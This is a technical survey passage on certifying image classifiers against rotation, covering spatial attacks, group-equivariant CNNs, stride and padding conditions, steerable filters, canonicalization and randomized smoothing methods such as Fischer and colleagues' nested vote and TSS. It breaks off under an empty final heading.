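# Invariant architectures, randomized smoothing and verification as robustness guarantees against rotation and other geometric changes

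## What does it mean to certify a classifier against rotation?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when tilted by ten degrees, but the classifier may label it differently. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that such label changes cannot happen. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that the classifier's answer stays the same for every change in a stated set, such as all rotations between −10° and 10°. Researchers have three ways to get such a guarantee for rotation. They can build the symmetry into the network's architecture, replace the network with a majority vote over randomly perturbed copies of the image (randomized smoothing), or compute bounds on the network's outputs that hold over a whole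 range of angles (bound propagation, a form of verification).

### Small rotations as attacks

Fawzi and Frossard reported in 2015 that small rotations and translations could fool networks on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32×32 pixels). In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues measured how much damage these two transformations do on their own, and added ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image in each direction (3 pixels on the small images and 24 on ImageNet). Their strongest attack was a grid search over 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which gives 775 versions of each image. An image counts as an error if the network mislabels any of them.

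Accuracy of the standard networks, in per cent:

| Dataset | Unchanged images | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Grid, rotation only | Grid, rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

Ten random tries, with no knowledge of the network's weights, were enough to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 20%. Gradient-based search, the usual way to find harmful pixel noise, was much less effective than the grid and left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 62.7%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low local maxima, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. They also found that the angles that fool a network on a given photograph tend to fall in several separate ranges.

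Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under the grid attack to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random changes to each image, and taking a vote over several transformed copies at test time, raised accuracy to 98%, 82% and 56% on the same datasets. Training against pixel noise did not help, and on MNIST the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 1.2%, well below the standard network's. Accuracy still collapsed when the researchers padded the images with black so that nothing left the frame, so lost image content was not the cause.

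Those networks are old, but the weakness remains. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that every convolutional network in its comparison lost accuracy steadily as the rotation grew from 0° to 20°. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests vision-language models on a different task, recognising one character as a rotated variant of another. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, accepted only 18% of the true matches on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since succeeded by newer models, did better but showed the same failure. The vision-language results are weaker evidence, because a model can label a tilted letter correctly without being able to compare it with an upright one.

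### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

The rest of the subject uses terms from the mathematics of symmetry. The definition of an orbit below is the textbook one, and the other definitions follow *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023).

- A group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo, and that includes the transformation that changes nothing. The four quarter turns of an image (0°, 90°, 180° and 270°) form a group, and so do all rotations of the plane.
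- A group action is a rule for how each element g of the group transforms an object x, written g·x, such that acting with h and then g equals acting once with their product. For pictures on an ideal, continuous plane, turning by 20° and then by 30° equals turning by 50°.
- The orbit of x is the set of all versions g·x. Under quarter turns, the orbit of a photograph has at most four members.
- A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x. The label "cat" stays "cat" when the photograph turns.
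- A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g and x. A map that marks the cat's outline turns together with the photograph.

The same group may act differently on inputs and outputs. If it doesn't change the outputs, as with class labels, equivariance reduces to invariance. Group-equivariant convolutional networks (G-CNNs), which share their filters across rotations or reflections as well as positions, use equivariant inner layers to produce an invariant final output.

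The rotations between −30° and 30° do not form a group, because two turns of 20° add up to 40°, which is outside the range. An invariant architecture covers a whole group, and therefore the entire orbit of an input, whereas a certificate can cover any range of angles. Covering the entire orbit is not always desirable, because full rotation invariance would make a 6 indistinguishable from a 9, as Schuchardt and colleagues point out.

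### The rotated image as a function of the angle

Take a grey image x with pixel values x(k,l) between 0 and 1, and measure coordinates from its centre. To fill in pixel (i,j) of the rotated image, a program asks which point of the original ends up there. It applies the inverse rotation and gets the point

$$(u,v) = (i\cos\theta + j\sin\theta,\; -i\sin\theta + j\cos\theta).$$

This point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. The method is called bilinear interpolation, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write it in this form:

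$$p_{i,j}(\theta) = \sum_{k,l} x(k,l)\,\max(0,\,1-|u-k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-l|).$$

In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues work through one pixel of an MNIST digit, on a grid where neighbouring pixels lie two units apart at odd coordinates. For a rotation by −45°, the inverse map sends pixel (5,1) to about (2.83, 4.24). Only pixels less than one grid step away in both directions get a positive weight. These are (1,3), (3,3), (1,5) and (3,5), and the weighted average of their values is about 0.30. As the angle changes, so do the weights and sometimes the neighbours, so each pixel value is a piecewise smooth function of the angle.

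Rotations of the plane compose exactly, but interpolated rotations do not. One rotation by 30° averages neighbouring pixels once. Two rotations by 15° average them twice, and the second average works on values that the first has already blurred. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, define the interpolation error as the difference between the two results:

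$$\epsilon(\beta,\gamma,x) = T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x),$$

where T stands for rotation followed by interpolation. To cover 99% of images, they needed to allow for an error with a Euclidean length of 0.45 on MNIST, 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 1.35 on ImageNet, even after blurring the images and masking their corners to keep the error down. The ImageNet figure is an estimate, because they sampled ten attack angles per image there instead of bounding the error over all of them. Quarter turns of a square image escape the problem, since they map the pixel grid onto itself.

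The error matters when the image received may already be tilted. With pixel noise, distance is symmetric, so if the classifier's answer is constant within distance r of the noisy image and the original lies within r, both get the same label. This reasoning fails for rotation because turning the tilted image back by the same angle does not restore the original. A proof that the answer is stable under further turns of the tilted image therefore does not show what label the original got.

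### The property to prove, and what an attack can show

Write x(θ) for the image rotated by θ, and f_i for the score that the network gives to class i. For an image of class c and an interval of angles [a,b], the property to prove is

$$f_c(x(\theta)) > f_i(x(\theta)) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [a,b] \text{ and every } i \neq c.$$

Equivalently, the smallest margin between the correct class and its closest rival, taken over the whole interval, must be positive.

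The interval contains infinitely many angles, so no finite list of tests can cover it. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who tries a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90°. If the attack fails at 30° and again at 30.00009°, some angle in between might still succeed. This doesn't matter in practice if the network's scores change slowly with the angle, but one has to prove that they do, and such a proof already provides most of what a certificate needs. Shifts by whole pixels, by contrast, are finite in number, so Mohapatra and colleagues check them all.

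An attack can therefore refute the property but never establish it. A certification method that succeeds proves the property, but a failure means either that some angle fools the network or that the method's bounds were too loose to tell. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides. Mohapatra and colleagues report both for the same networks. For one MNIST network, the average certified angle was 46.2° and the average angle at which a grid attack succeeded was 51.4°, so only a small range is unresolved. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 10.7° and 30.8°, which leaves a much wider range unresolved. Complete methods, which always decide the question, exist for some networks, but the underlying problem is NP-complete and these methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size. Most work therefore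 accepts some looseness in the bounds.

Certified accuracy turns these proofs into a score. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that carry a certificate for the stated set of changes. Both conditions matter. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly stable, and a certificate is available for every image, but its certified accuracy is just the share of dogs in the test set. The true accuracy under the worst allowed rotation lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack. (For methods that rely on random sampling, the lower end holds with high probability.)

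### What kind of guarantee a proof gives

Guarantees differ in how many inputs one proof covers and in whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. An invariant architecture guarantees by construction that f(g·x) = f(x) for every image, with no computation per image, though the label may still be wrong. Bound propagation gives a deterministic guarantee for one image at a time. Randomized smoothing usually gives a guarantee for one image with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, which means that the sampling procedure issues a false certificate in at most one run in a thousand, not that the label may change at one angle in a thousand.

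Researchers developed both smoothing and bound propagation for pixel noise first, and the basic versions are simple. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network gives most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ hits every pixel. If the top label has probability at least p, with p above one half, the smoothed answer is constant for every change to the image with Euclidean length below

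$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies, and this is where the stated confidence comes from. The theorem assumes nothing about the network inside.

Interval bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, which for a rotation are the extremes the pixel can reach over all angles in the interval. The method then passes these bounds through the network. At a weighted sum, the lower bound combines the lower inputs where the weight is positive with the upper inputs where it is negative, and the upper bound does the reverse. A ReLU, the common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, applies to both bounds. If the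 last layer's lower bound for class c exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the network predicts c at every angle in the interval. The method's weakness is that it ignores the link between pixels. A single angle fixes all of them together, but the intervals also include images in which each pixel takes its extreme independently. Balunović and colleagues note that the resulting loss of precision accumulates with every step.

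### Why a pixel-noise certificate does not cover rotation

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original. The ball covered by a smoothing certificate almost never contains the image's rotated copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certify 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A radius of 1 allows a thousand pixels to change by 8 steps each on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

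A rotation by 5° moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels. If this carries an edge between black and white across just 100 pixel values, each changes by 1 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the Euclidean distance between the original and rotated images is at least √100 = 10, more than three times the largest of those radii. Measured by the largest change in any pixel, the distance is 1, and a ball of that radius around an image contains every possible image.

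Enlarging the ball does not help because, as Schuchardt and colleagues argue, a ball large enough to contain all symmetric copies of an input would also contain inputs with a different meaning, for which the prediction ought to change. The mismatch also occurs without interpolation. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) tests MNIST digits as point clouds, sets of coordinates that can be rotated without resampling. An ordinary smoothing certificate, which treats the classifier as a black box, failed there even at small angles.

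Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) observe in *TSS* that rotations and similar attacks change many pixels by a lot but have only a few parameters. A planar rotation has just one, its angle. This makes the problem tractable, because a certificate can cover a range of angles directly without also covering every other image equally far away in pixel distance.

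## What does an invariant architecture guarantee, and at which angles?

An ordinary convolutional network slides each filter over the image and records how strongly the pixels under it match. This record shifts with the image, but when the image rotates, the record changes in no simple way because the filter keeps its old orientation. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved this for quarter turns by applying every filter in four orientations at every position. A single proof shows that the label from such a network stays the same when any image is rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°, but it does not cover the angles in between.

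### A G-CNN for quarter turns, step by step

The first layer, called the lifting layer, makes four copies of each filter, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and slides each copy over the image. It therefore outputs four maps per filter instead of one. Write x for the image, ψ for the filter, and g for a position and an orientation taken together. The response at g is a sum over the pixels y:

$$[x \star \psi](g) = \sum_{y} x(y)\,\psi(g^{-1}y).$$

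Take this image and filter:

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&3&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \psi=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter fits in four places. Its response at the top left is 1·1 + 2·2 + 0·0 + 0·3 = 5. Turning the image counterclockwise by 90° changes its rows to (0 0 0), (2 3 1) and (1 0 0). We then apply the same four filter copies to the turned image. Each cell below gives the top row of a 2×2 map, then the bottom row.

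| Filter turned by | Upright image | Image turned by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 2 / 6 3 | 0 0 / 8 5 |
| 90° | 2 7 / 0 7 | 2 3 / 5 6 |
| 180° | 3 6 / 1 2 | 7 7 / 2 0 |
| 270° | 8 0 / 5 0 | 6 2 / 3 1 |

Both columns hold the same sixteen numbers. When the image is turned by 90°, the 0° map also turns by 90° and moves to the 90° row. The other maps turn and move to the next row in the same way, with the last moving to the first. The maximum over all positions and orientations is 8 for both images. An ordinary convolution would have only the 0° row, so its maximum would rise from 6 to 8 when the image is turned.

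Later layers receive a stack of four maps, so their filters have four planes as well, one for each orientation. To turn such a filter, the network rotates every plane and moves the planes on by one place. With z for the incoming stack, and h running over positions and orientations, the layer computes

$$[z \star \psi](g) = \sum_{h} z(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h).$$

These layers can detect how parts lie relative to each other, for instance a horizontal stroke that meets a vertical one. A network that takes the maximum over orientations after every layer is also invariant, but it discards this information. On randomly rotated MNIST digits, Cohen and Welling measured a test error of 5.03% for an ordinary network, 3.21% with pooling over orientations after every layer, and 2.28% with pooling only at the end. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023)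 describes pooling at the end as typical. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) explains that pooling over orientations alone at the end gives a map that turns with the tissue, which suits segmentation. A classifier pools over positions too.

The proof that each layer is equivariant takes one line. Suppose a transformation u turns the incoming stack, so that the value at h is now z(u⁻¹h). Then

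$$\sum_{h} z(u^{-1}h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h) = \sum_{h} z(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}uh) = [z \star \psi](u^{-1}g).$$

The first step renames h as uh, which is valid because u only reorders the elements of the group and the sum doesn't depend on their order. The output is the old output, turned by u. A ReLU preserves this relation because it acts on each number separately. Biases and normalization also preserve it if they treat all four orientation maps alike. The final maximum or average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so f(gx) = f(x) for the whole network.

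### What follows from exact invariance

Suppose a classifier f satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every image x and every rotation g in a group, and that these rotations do not change an image's true label. If f labels x correctly, that prediction is a certificate that f also labels every rotated copy gx correctly. Certified accuracy over the group therefore equals ordinary accuracy on unchanged images.

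The guarantee also holds even if the received image has already been rotated by a quarter turn. Quarter turns need no interpolation, so the model gives the received image and the original the same label.

Invariance does not guarantee a correct label. An invariant classifier that mislabels an upright photograph mislabels all four versions of it. Where the true label changes within an orbit, as with 6 and 9, errors are unavoidable. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) derives lower bounds on an invariant model's error in such cases. In its regression experiments, trained networks' errors came close to those bounds.

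### How stride, padding and cropping can break the guarantee

Real networks shrink their feature maps, usually by moving a filter or pooling window more than one pixel at a time. The step length is called the stride. In a row of 5 pixels, a window 2 pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1–2 and 3–4 and misses pixel 5. After a half turn, it misses the pixel that used to be first. The layer now works on different data, so the proof above no longer applies.

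Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, derived the condition that rules this out. For input width i, window width k and stride s, every layer must satisfy

$$(i-k) \bmod s = 0.$$

The windows then reach exactly from edge to edge, and their positions are symmetric about the centre of the image. With a 3-pixel filter and a stride of 2, an image 33 pixels wide meets the condition, but one 32 pixels wide does not. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small G-CNN to tell an image from its own quarter turn, which an invariant network cannot do. The network separated the two perfectly at 32 pixels but failed to separate them at 33.

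Networks also learn to use this loophole without being explicitly trained to. In a G-CNN trained on ordinary ImageNet classification, the equivariance error in the last stage was higher after training than with random weights. The error also grew during training on images of tissue, which have no natural upright position. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks of both kinds.

| Dataset | Network | Standard test images | Average over four quarter turns |
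|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary CNN | 93.20 | 52.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | G-CNN, condition violated | 94.80 | 79.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | G-CNN, condition met | 93.41 | 93.41 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary CNN | 70.00 | 48.10 |
| ImageNet | G-CNN, condition violated | 72.48 | 60.01 |
| ImageNet | G-CNN, condition met | 72.55 | 72.55 |

The two accuracies agree only where the condition holds, as the theorem predicts. For these G-CNNs, 93.41% and 72.55% are certified accuracies over the four quarter turns. The name G-CNN therefore does not establish the guarantee, and one has to check the arithmetic of every layer.

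The easiest fix is to change the input size. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes the same fault and replaces each strided convolution with an unstrided one followed by max pooling. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces subsampling layers that stay exactly equivariant.

The proof still holds with the same number of zeros padded on all four sides, because the padding turns with the image, but an extra row on one side only would break it. A crop commutes with quarter turns if it is square and centred. At other angles, the corners of the photograph leave the frame and empty corners appear. Edixhoven and colleagues blacked out everything beyond the largest inscribed circle, in both training and testing, so that these corners could not reveal the angle. They also found that padding strongly affected accuracy on unseen rotations,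 but could not explain why.

### Why finer symmetry does not certify a range on pixels

Between −30° and 30°, the quarter-turn proof covers only 0°, the unrotated image, so it gives no protection against rotations in this range. Small rotations alone do not form a group, so covering more angles would require a group that divides the full circle more finely. A group of 24 orientations, 15° apart, would cover five angles in the range but not the angles between them. Covering every angle would require the group of all rotations.

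Neither group is a symmetry of the pixel grid. According to *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019), the only exact symmetries of a square grid that keep its centre in place are quarter turns and reflections. At any other angle, the filter, the image or both need values between pixels.

Steerable filters deal with the filter's part of the problem. Their building blocks, called circular harmonics, are patterns of the form R(r)e^{ikφ}, with r the distance from the centre and φ the angle around it. If m_k is the response to such a pattern, turning an ideal, continuous image by θ multiplies it by a known factor:

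$$m_k \mapsto e^{ik\theta}\,m_k.$$

The network can therefore compute responses at many orientations without resampling a turned filter. Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath (2017) present this as the main advantage in *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*. The size |m_k| is also invariant. So is α_k − kα₁, where α_k is the phase of m_k, because the turn adds kθ to both terms. Karella, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal*, build a network from just these sizes and phase differences, and show that they keep all the information in the responses except the orientation, as long as m₁ is not zero.

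This invariance is exact for every angle on a continuous plane but only approximate on pixels, for two reasons. First, interpolation alters the rotated image, so it is no longer an exact rotation of the original. Second, the filter has to be sampled on the pixel grid. Each ring near the filter's centre has only a few pixels, so a pattern with many oscillations can look like one with fewer, which turns at the wrong rate. Designers discard the patterns with the most oscillations to limit this effect. *SO(2) and O(2) Equivariance in Image Recognition with Bessel-Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) presents a network with a theoretical guarantee for all angles, but acknowledges that exactness is rarely possible on digital images.

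In *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, Kundu and Kondor (2025) bound the resulting error for a single layer. Their bound has two interpolation terms and a third term that depends on the number of angles at which the layer samples its filters. The interpolation terms are zero for quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts, but generally not at other angles. Sampling more angles reduces only the third term.

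Using more orientations reduces equivariance error on average. In *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration* (2023), the mean relative error over 100 images and 10 random angles fell from 0.852 with one orientation to 0.428 with four, 0.259 with eight and 0.068 with 24. But an attacker looks for the worst case, not the average. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo searched rotations within 10° in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) and still found errors in G-CNNs and in networks built from circular harmonics.

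### When a small error amounts to a certificate

An approximately invariant network can still have a certificate for a range of angles, if its scores move too little to change the winner. Let f_i(x) be the score for class i, c the correct class, and

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{i\neq c} f_i(x)$$

the margin on the unrotated image. Suppose someone proves that no score changes by more than ε at any angle θ in [a,b]. In the worst case the correct score falls by ε while a rival's rises by ε, so the margin at any angle in the range is at least m(x) − 2ε. The label is certain to stay the same if

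$$m(x) > 2\varepsilon.$$

With a margin of 1.5, a proven ε of 0.5 is small enough to guarantee that the predicted class doesn't change, but 0.8 is too large. If ε instead bounds the Euclidean length of the change in the whole score vector, the condition relaxes to m(x) > √2·ε. Under exact invariance ε is zero, and the margin is the same for every member of the orbit, as *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) points out.

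Published error measurements usually fail this test. Karella and colleagues measure the Euclidean distance between the scores for an upright image and for its rotated version, which is the right kind of quantity, but a measurement covers only the angles and images tested. A certificate needs an ε that holds at every angle in the range, either for the image in question or for all images the network might receive, and a comparison of that ε with the image's margin. An average over a test set, however small, neither bounds the error at every angle nor compares it with the image's margin.

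Theoretical bounds on whole networks exist, and their difficulty is size. The restoration paper proves that the equivariance error of a network with t orientations, filter width p and pixel spacing h is at most

$$C_1h^2 + C_2\,p\,h\,t^{-1}$$

at any angle. The proof treats the image as samples of a smooth function with bounded first and second derivatives, a property that the pixels alone cannot confirm. Both constants also contain a product over all layers, in which each factor is the number of input channels times p² times the largest filter value. The paper argues that common ways of initializing weights keep each factor bounded. That doesn't keep the product small, since a factor of 2 in each of 20 layers already multiplies to more than a million. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) extends this type of analysis to filters that learn part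 of their symmetry, which adds an error term for the learned parameters. Such bounds explain why finer grids and more orientations help, but they are unlikely to fall below a classifier's margin. Proofs for the angles between quarter turns need methods that examine the particular network and image.

### Point clouds and standard poses

The obstacle is the grid, and it disappears when the data have none. A point cloud is a list of coordinates, such as a laser scanner produces. Rotating it means multiplying each point by a rotation matrix R, with no resampling, and distances survive exactly:

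$$\|Rp_i - Rp_j\| = \|p_i - p_j\|.$$

A classifier that uses only the distances between points is invariant to every rotation. Rounding in the computation may change the last digits of its scores, but this could change the label only where two classes are almost tied.

Canonicalization is another way to obtain invariance. It rotates every input to a standard pose and then passes it to a classifier, which can be of any kind. All rotated copies of an input reach the classifier in the same pose, so it needs no special filters. In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) rotate images until the average brightness gradient points upwards, and align point clouds with their principal axes. With this alignment, a point-cloud classifier was 78.45% accurate on the original clouds, on average over 256 rotations, and in the worst case. On images the three accuracies differed,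 because interpolation changes both the image and the estimate of its pose.

The weakness of this approach is that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the standard pose. Consider a rule that turns a flat point cloud until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If that point is at (0.001, 0), the cloud stays as it is. If the point moves to (−0.001, 0), a change of only 0.002 in one coordinate, the rule turns the whole cloud by 180° and the classifier receives a very different input. The image rule has the same weakness where the average gradient is zero, because no direction then counts as upwards.

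Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no rule for rotating point clouds to a standard pose is continuous in two or more dimensions when there are at least as many points as dimensions. A small change in the input can therefore make the chosen pose jump. The classifier is still invariant to rotation, but it may not be robust to small noise, which matters if an attacker can both rotate the input and add noise. Dym and colleagues restore continuity by averaging the classifier over several poses, with weights that depend on the input. For n points in the plane, n poses are enough, whereas an equally weighted average over any finite number of poses cannot guarantee continuity.

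## How does randomized smoothing certify a range of angles?

Built-in symmetry covers quarter turns exactly, but the angles between them need a proof for the particular network and image. Randomized smoothing can supply one without examining the network's layers, because it uses only the output labels. The simplest version rotates the image by many random angles and returns the most frequent label. If two interpolated rotations in a row were exactly equivalent to one rotation by the combined angle, this vote would also certify how many degrees the image could be turned without changing the returned label.

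### The ideal case

Write T_β(x) for the image x rotated by β, and suppose for now that rotating by γ and then by β always equals rotating once by β + γ. Draw β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the network answers with class c, and suppose that p is above one half. Fischer and colleagues prove that the majority label is then c for every rotation γ with

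$$|\gamma| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 30° and p = 0.9, the limit is 30° × 1.28, or about 38°.

To see why, suppose an attacker turns the image by a positive angle γ. The vote then shows the network the original image at angles β + γ, which are centred on γ instead of 0. All we know about the network is that it answers c on some set of angles that had probability 0.9 before the shift. The shift does the most damage if this set consists of all angles below 38.4°, because it pushes probability out past the upper end. The probability of c is then

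$$\Phi\left(\frac{38.4^\circ-\gamma}{30^\circ}\right),$$

which is 73% at γ = 20° and 50% at γ = 38.4°. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, no other set with the same starting probability does worse. Class c therefore keeps its majority up to 38.4°.

The formula is the same as the one for pixel noise, with degrees in place of pixel distance. It doesn't matter how many pixels the rotation changes. A larger σ extends the range only if the network still recognizes most images at the larger random tilts. (Drawing the angles uniformly from the full circle would, in this ideal case, give every orientation the same vote.)

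### How interpolation breaks the proof

The attacker submits T_γ(x), and smoothing rotates it again by β, so the network's input is T_β(T_γ(x)) rather than T_{β+γ}(x). The two images differ by the interpolation error, so the network may label them differently.

To measure how often interpolation error matters, Fischer and colleagues ignored it, computed the radius from the formula for 30 images per dataset, and then tried rotations within that radius. The smoothed label changed for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 images, one ImageNet image and no MNIST digits. With networks retrained on images with black corners, the CIFAR-10 count was still 10. The count fell to zero when the researchers used the known attack angle to replace the two rotations with a single one, which suggests that interpolation caused those failures.

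The vote's radius is not a certificate, but the vote is still a good practical defence. Against the worst of 100 random rotations within ±30°, it raised accuracy from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet, without retraining the networks.

### Absorbing the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues handle interpolation error by nesting one majority vote inside another. The inner classifier adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and takes a majority vote, so it has a certified radius in pixel distance. Let E be an upper bound on the Euclidean length of the interpolation error. If the inner classifier's radius is at least E, it gives the same label to an image rotated twice and to the image rotated once by the total angle. The outer vote, taken over random angles, then gives the same result as if rotations composed exactly, so the formula in degrees applies again.

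The bound E has to cover every angle the attacker may choose, but it may fail for a small share ρ of the random angles β. This lowers p to p − ρ in the formula. With ρ = 0.001, the 38.4° in the example becomes 38.3°, so rare failures reduce the angle only slightly.

A large E makes certification much harder. On ImageNet, with E = 1.35 and pixel noise of 0.55, the inner radius reaches E only if at least 99.3% of the noisy copies get the same label. Each random angle also needs its own set of noisy copies. The ImageNet runs used 50 angles with 2,500 copies each, or 125,000 network evaluations per image, and the MNIST runs used two million.

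The strength of the guarantee depends on where E comes from. The names in the first column are those of the paper.

| Method | Treatment of the interpolation error | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| BaseSPT (heuristic) | Ignores it | Nothing formal |
| DistSPT, per image (distributional) | Bounds it for each test image, starting from the known original | Certified accuracy on the test set, which should carry over to new images from the same source. A new image that may already be rotated gets no certificate |
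| DistSPT, per dataset (distributional) | Estimates one bound in advance from training images | A received image has the same label as its original, provided that the original is among the share of images that the bound covers, such as 99% |
| IndivSPT (individual) | Bounds it for each received image, over every original that could have produced it | This received image has the same label as its unseen original, if the attack angle was in the stated range |

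All the formal promises also depend on sampling, and hold with 99% confidence in the experiments.

IndivSPT has to work backwards from the rotated image. Take an MNIST digit on the grid of odd coordinates used earlier, and suppose the attacker rotated it by between 23° and 26°. Pixel (5,1) of the rotated image then got its value from somewhere in a small rectangle near (4.1, 3.0) in the original. Pixel (3,3) of the original contributed to that value, and the other contributing pixels have values between 0 and 1, so the rotated pixel's value limits the possible values of pixel (3,3). Together with the limits from other rotated pixels, this means pixel (3,3) was between 0.73 and 1. Repeating this for every original pixel gives a set that contains all possible originals, and interval arithmetic bounds the interpolation error over that set.

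This works on small images. For MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, the smoothed classifier labeled 82% correctly, and IndivSPT certified that the label matched the original's for 81%. On ImageNet, the set of possible originals is much too large. It led to error bounds of around 40, but the method can handle at most about 2.

The per-dataset version of DistSPT reached certified accuracies of 85% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet for rotations within ±30°. The ImageNet figure holds only against random attacks, because the error bound there is an estimate. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with the same image size and the same E, the figure was 50%. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the network's robustness to pixel noise and not the image size. (These numbers are from a corrected version of the paper. The one published in 2020 had a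 bug in the code.)

### Avoiding the second rotation

Li and colleagues take a different route in TSS, short for transformation-specific smoothing. They call a transformation φ resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with another parameter:

$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta) = \phi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta)),$$

where γ_α is a smooth, one-to-one function with a non-vanishing derivative. Gaussian blur is resolvable. If the parameter is the squared radius of the blur, blurring with 4 and then with 9 equals blurring once with 13. For such transformations, a vote over random parameters gives a certificate directly, as in the ideal case above.

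Interpolated rotation is not resolvable, but it belongs to a wider class that Li and colleagues call differentially resolvable. Here a resolvable transformation ψ leads from any rotated version of x to any other:

$$\phi(x,\alpha) = \psi(\phi(x,\beta),\,\delta_x(\alpha,\beta)).$$

For rotation, they let ψ add a difference image to the pixels, so δ is φ(x,α) − φ(x,β). This turns a change of angle into a change of pixels. A photograph rotated by 10.01° is the photograph rotated by 10° plus a small pixel change, and a pixel-noise certificate covers every small pixel change. Both images are single rotations of the same original, so it no longer matters that rotations fail to compose.

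The smoothed classifier in this method adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and does not randomize the angle at all. The angles serve only as checkpoints during certification. Choose N of them, α₁ to α_N, in the range [a,b]. Let p_i be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy of φ(x,α_i) gets class c, where c is the same at every checkpoint. Define the largest distance from any rotated image to its nearest checkpoint as

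$$M_S = \max_{\alpha\in[a,b]}\;\min_{1\le i\le N}\;\|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2.$$

The smoothed classifier returns c at every angle in [a,b] if

$$M_S < \sigma \min_{1\le i\le N}\Phi^{-1}(p_i).$$

The right-hand side is the smallest pixel-noise radius at any checkpoint. Every rotated image lies within M_S of some checkpoint, and so inside its certified ball. With σ = 0.5 and M_S = 0.6, for example, p_i must exceed 88.5% at every checkpoint. The paper's version also has a term for the runner-up class, and it reduces to this one when that class's probability bound is 1 − p_i.

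Placing the checkpoints closer together reduces M_S. This is an advantage over the nested vote, where sampling more angles does not reduce the interpolation error. However, every checkpoint needs its own vote over noisy copies.

### Bounding the distance between checkpoints

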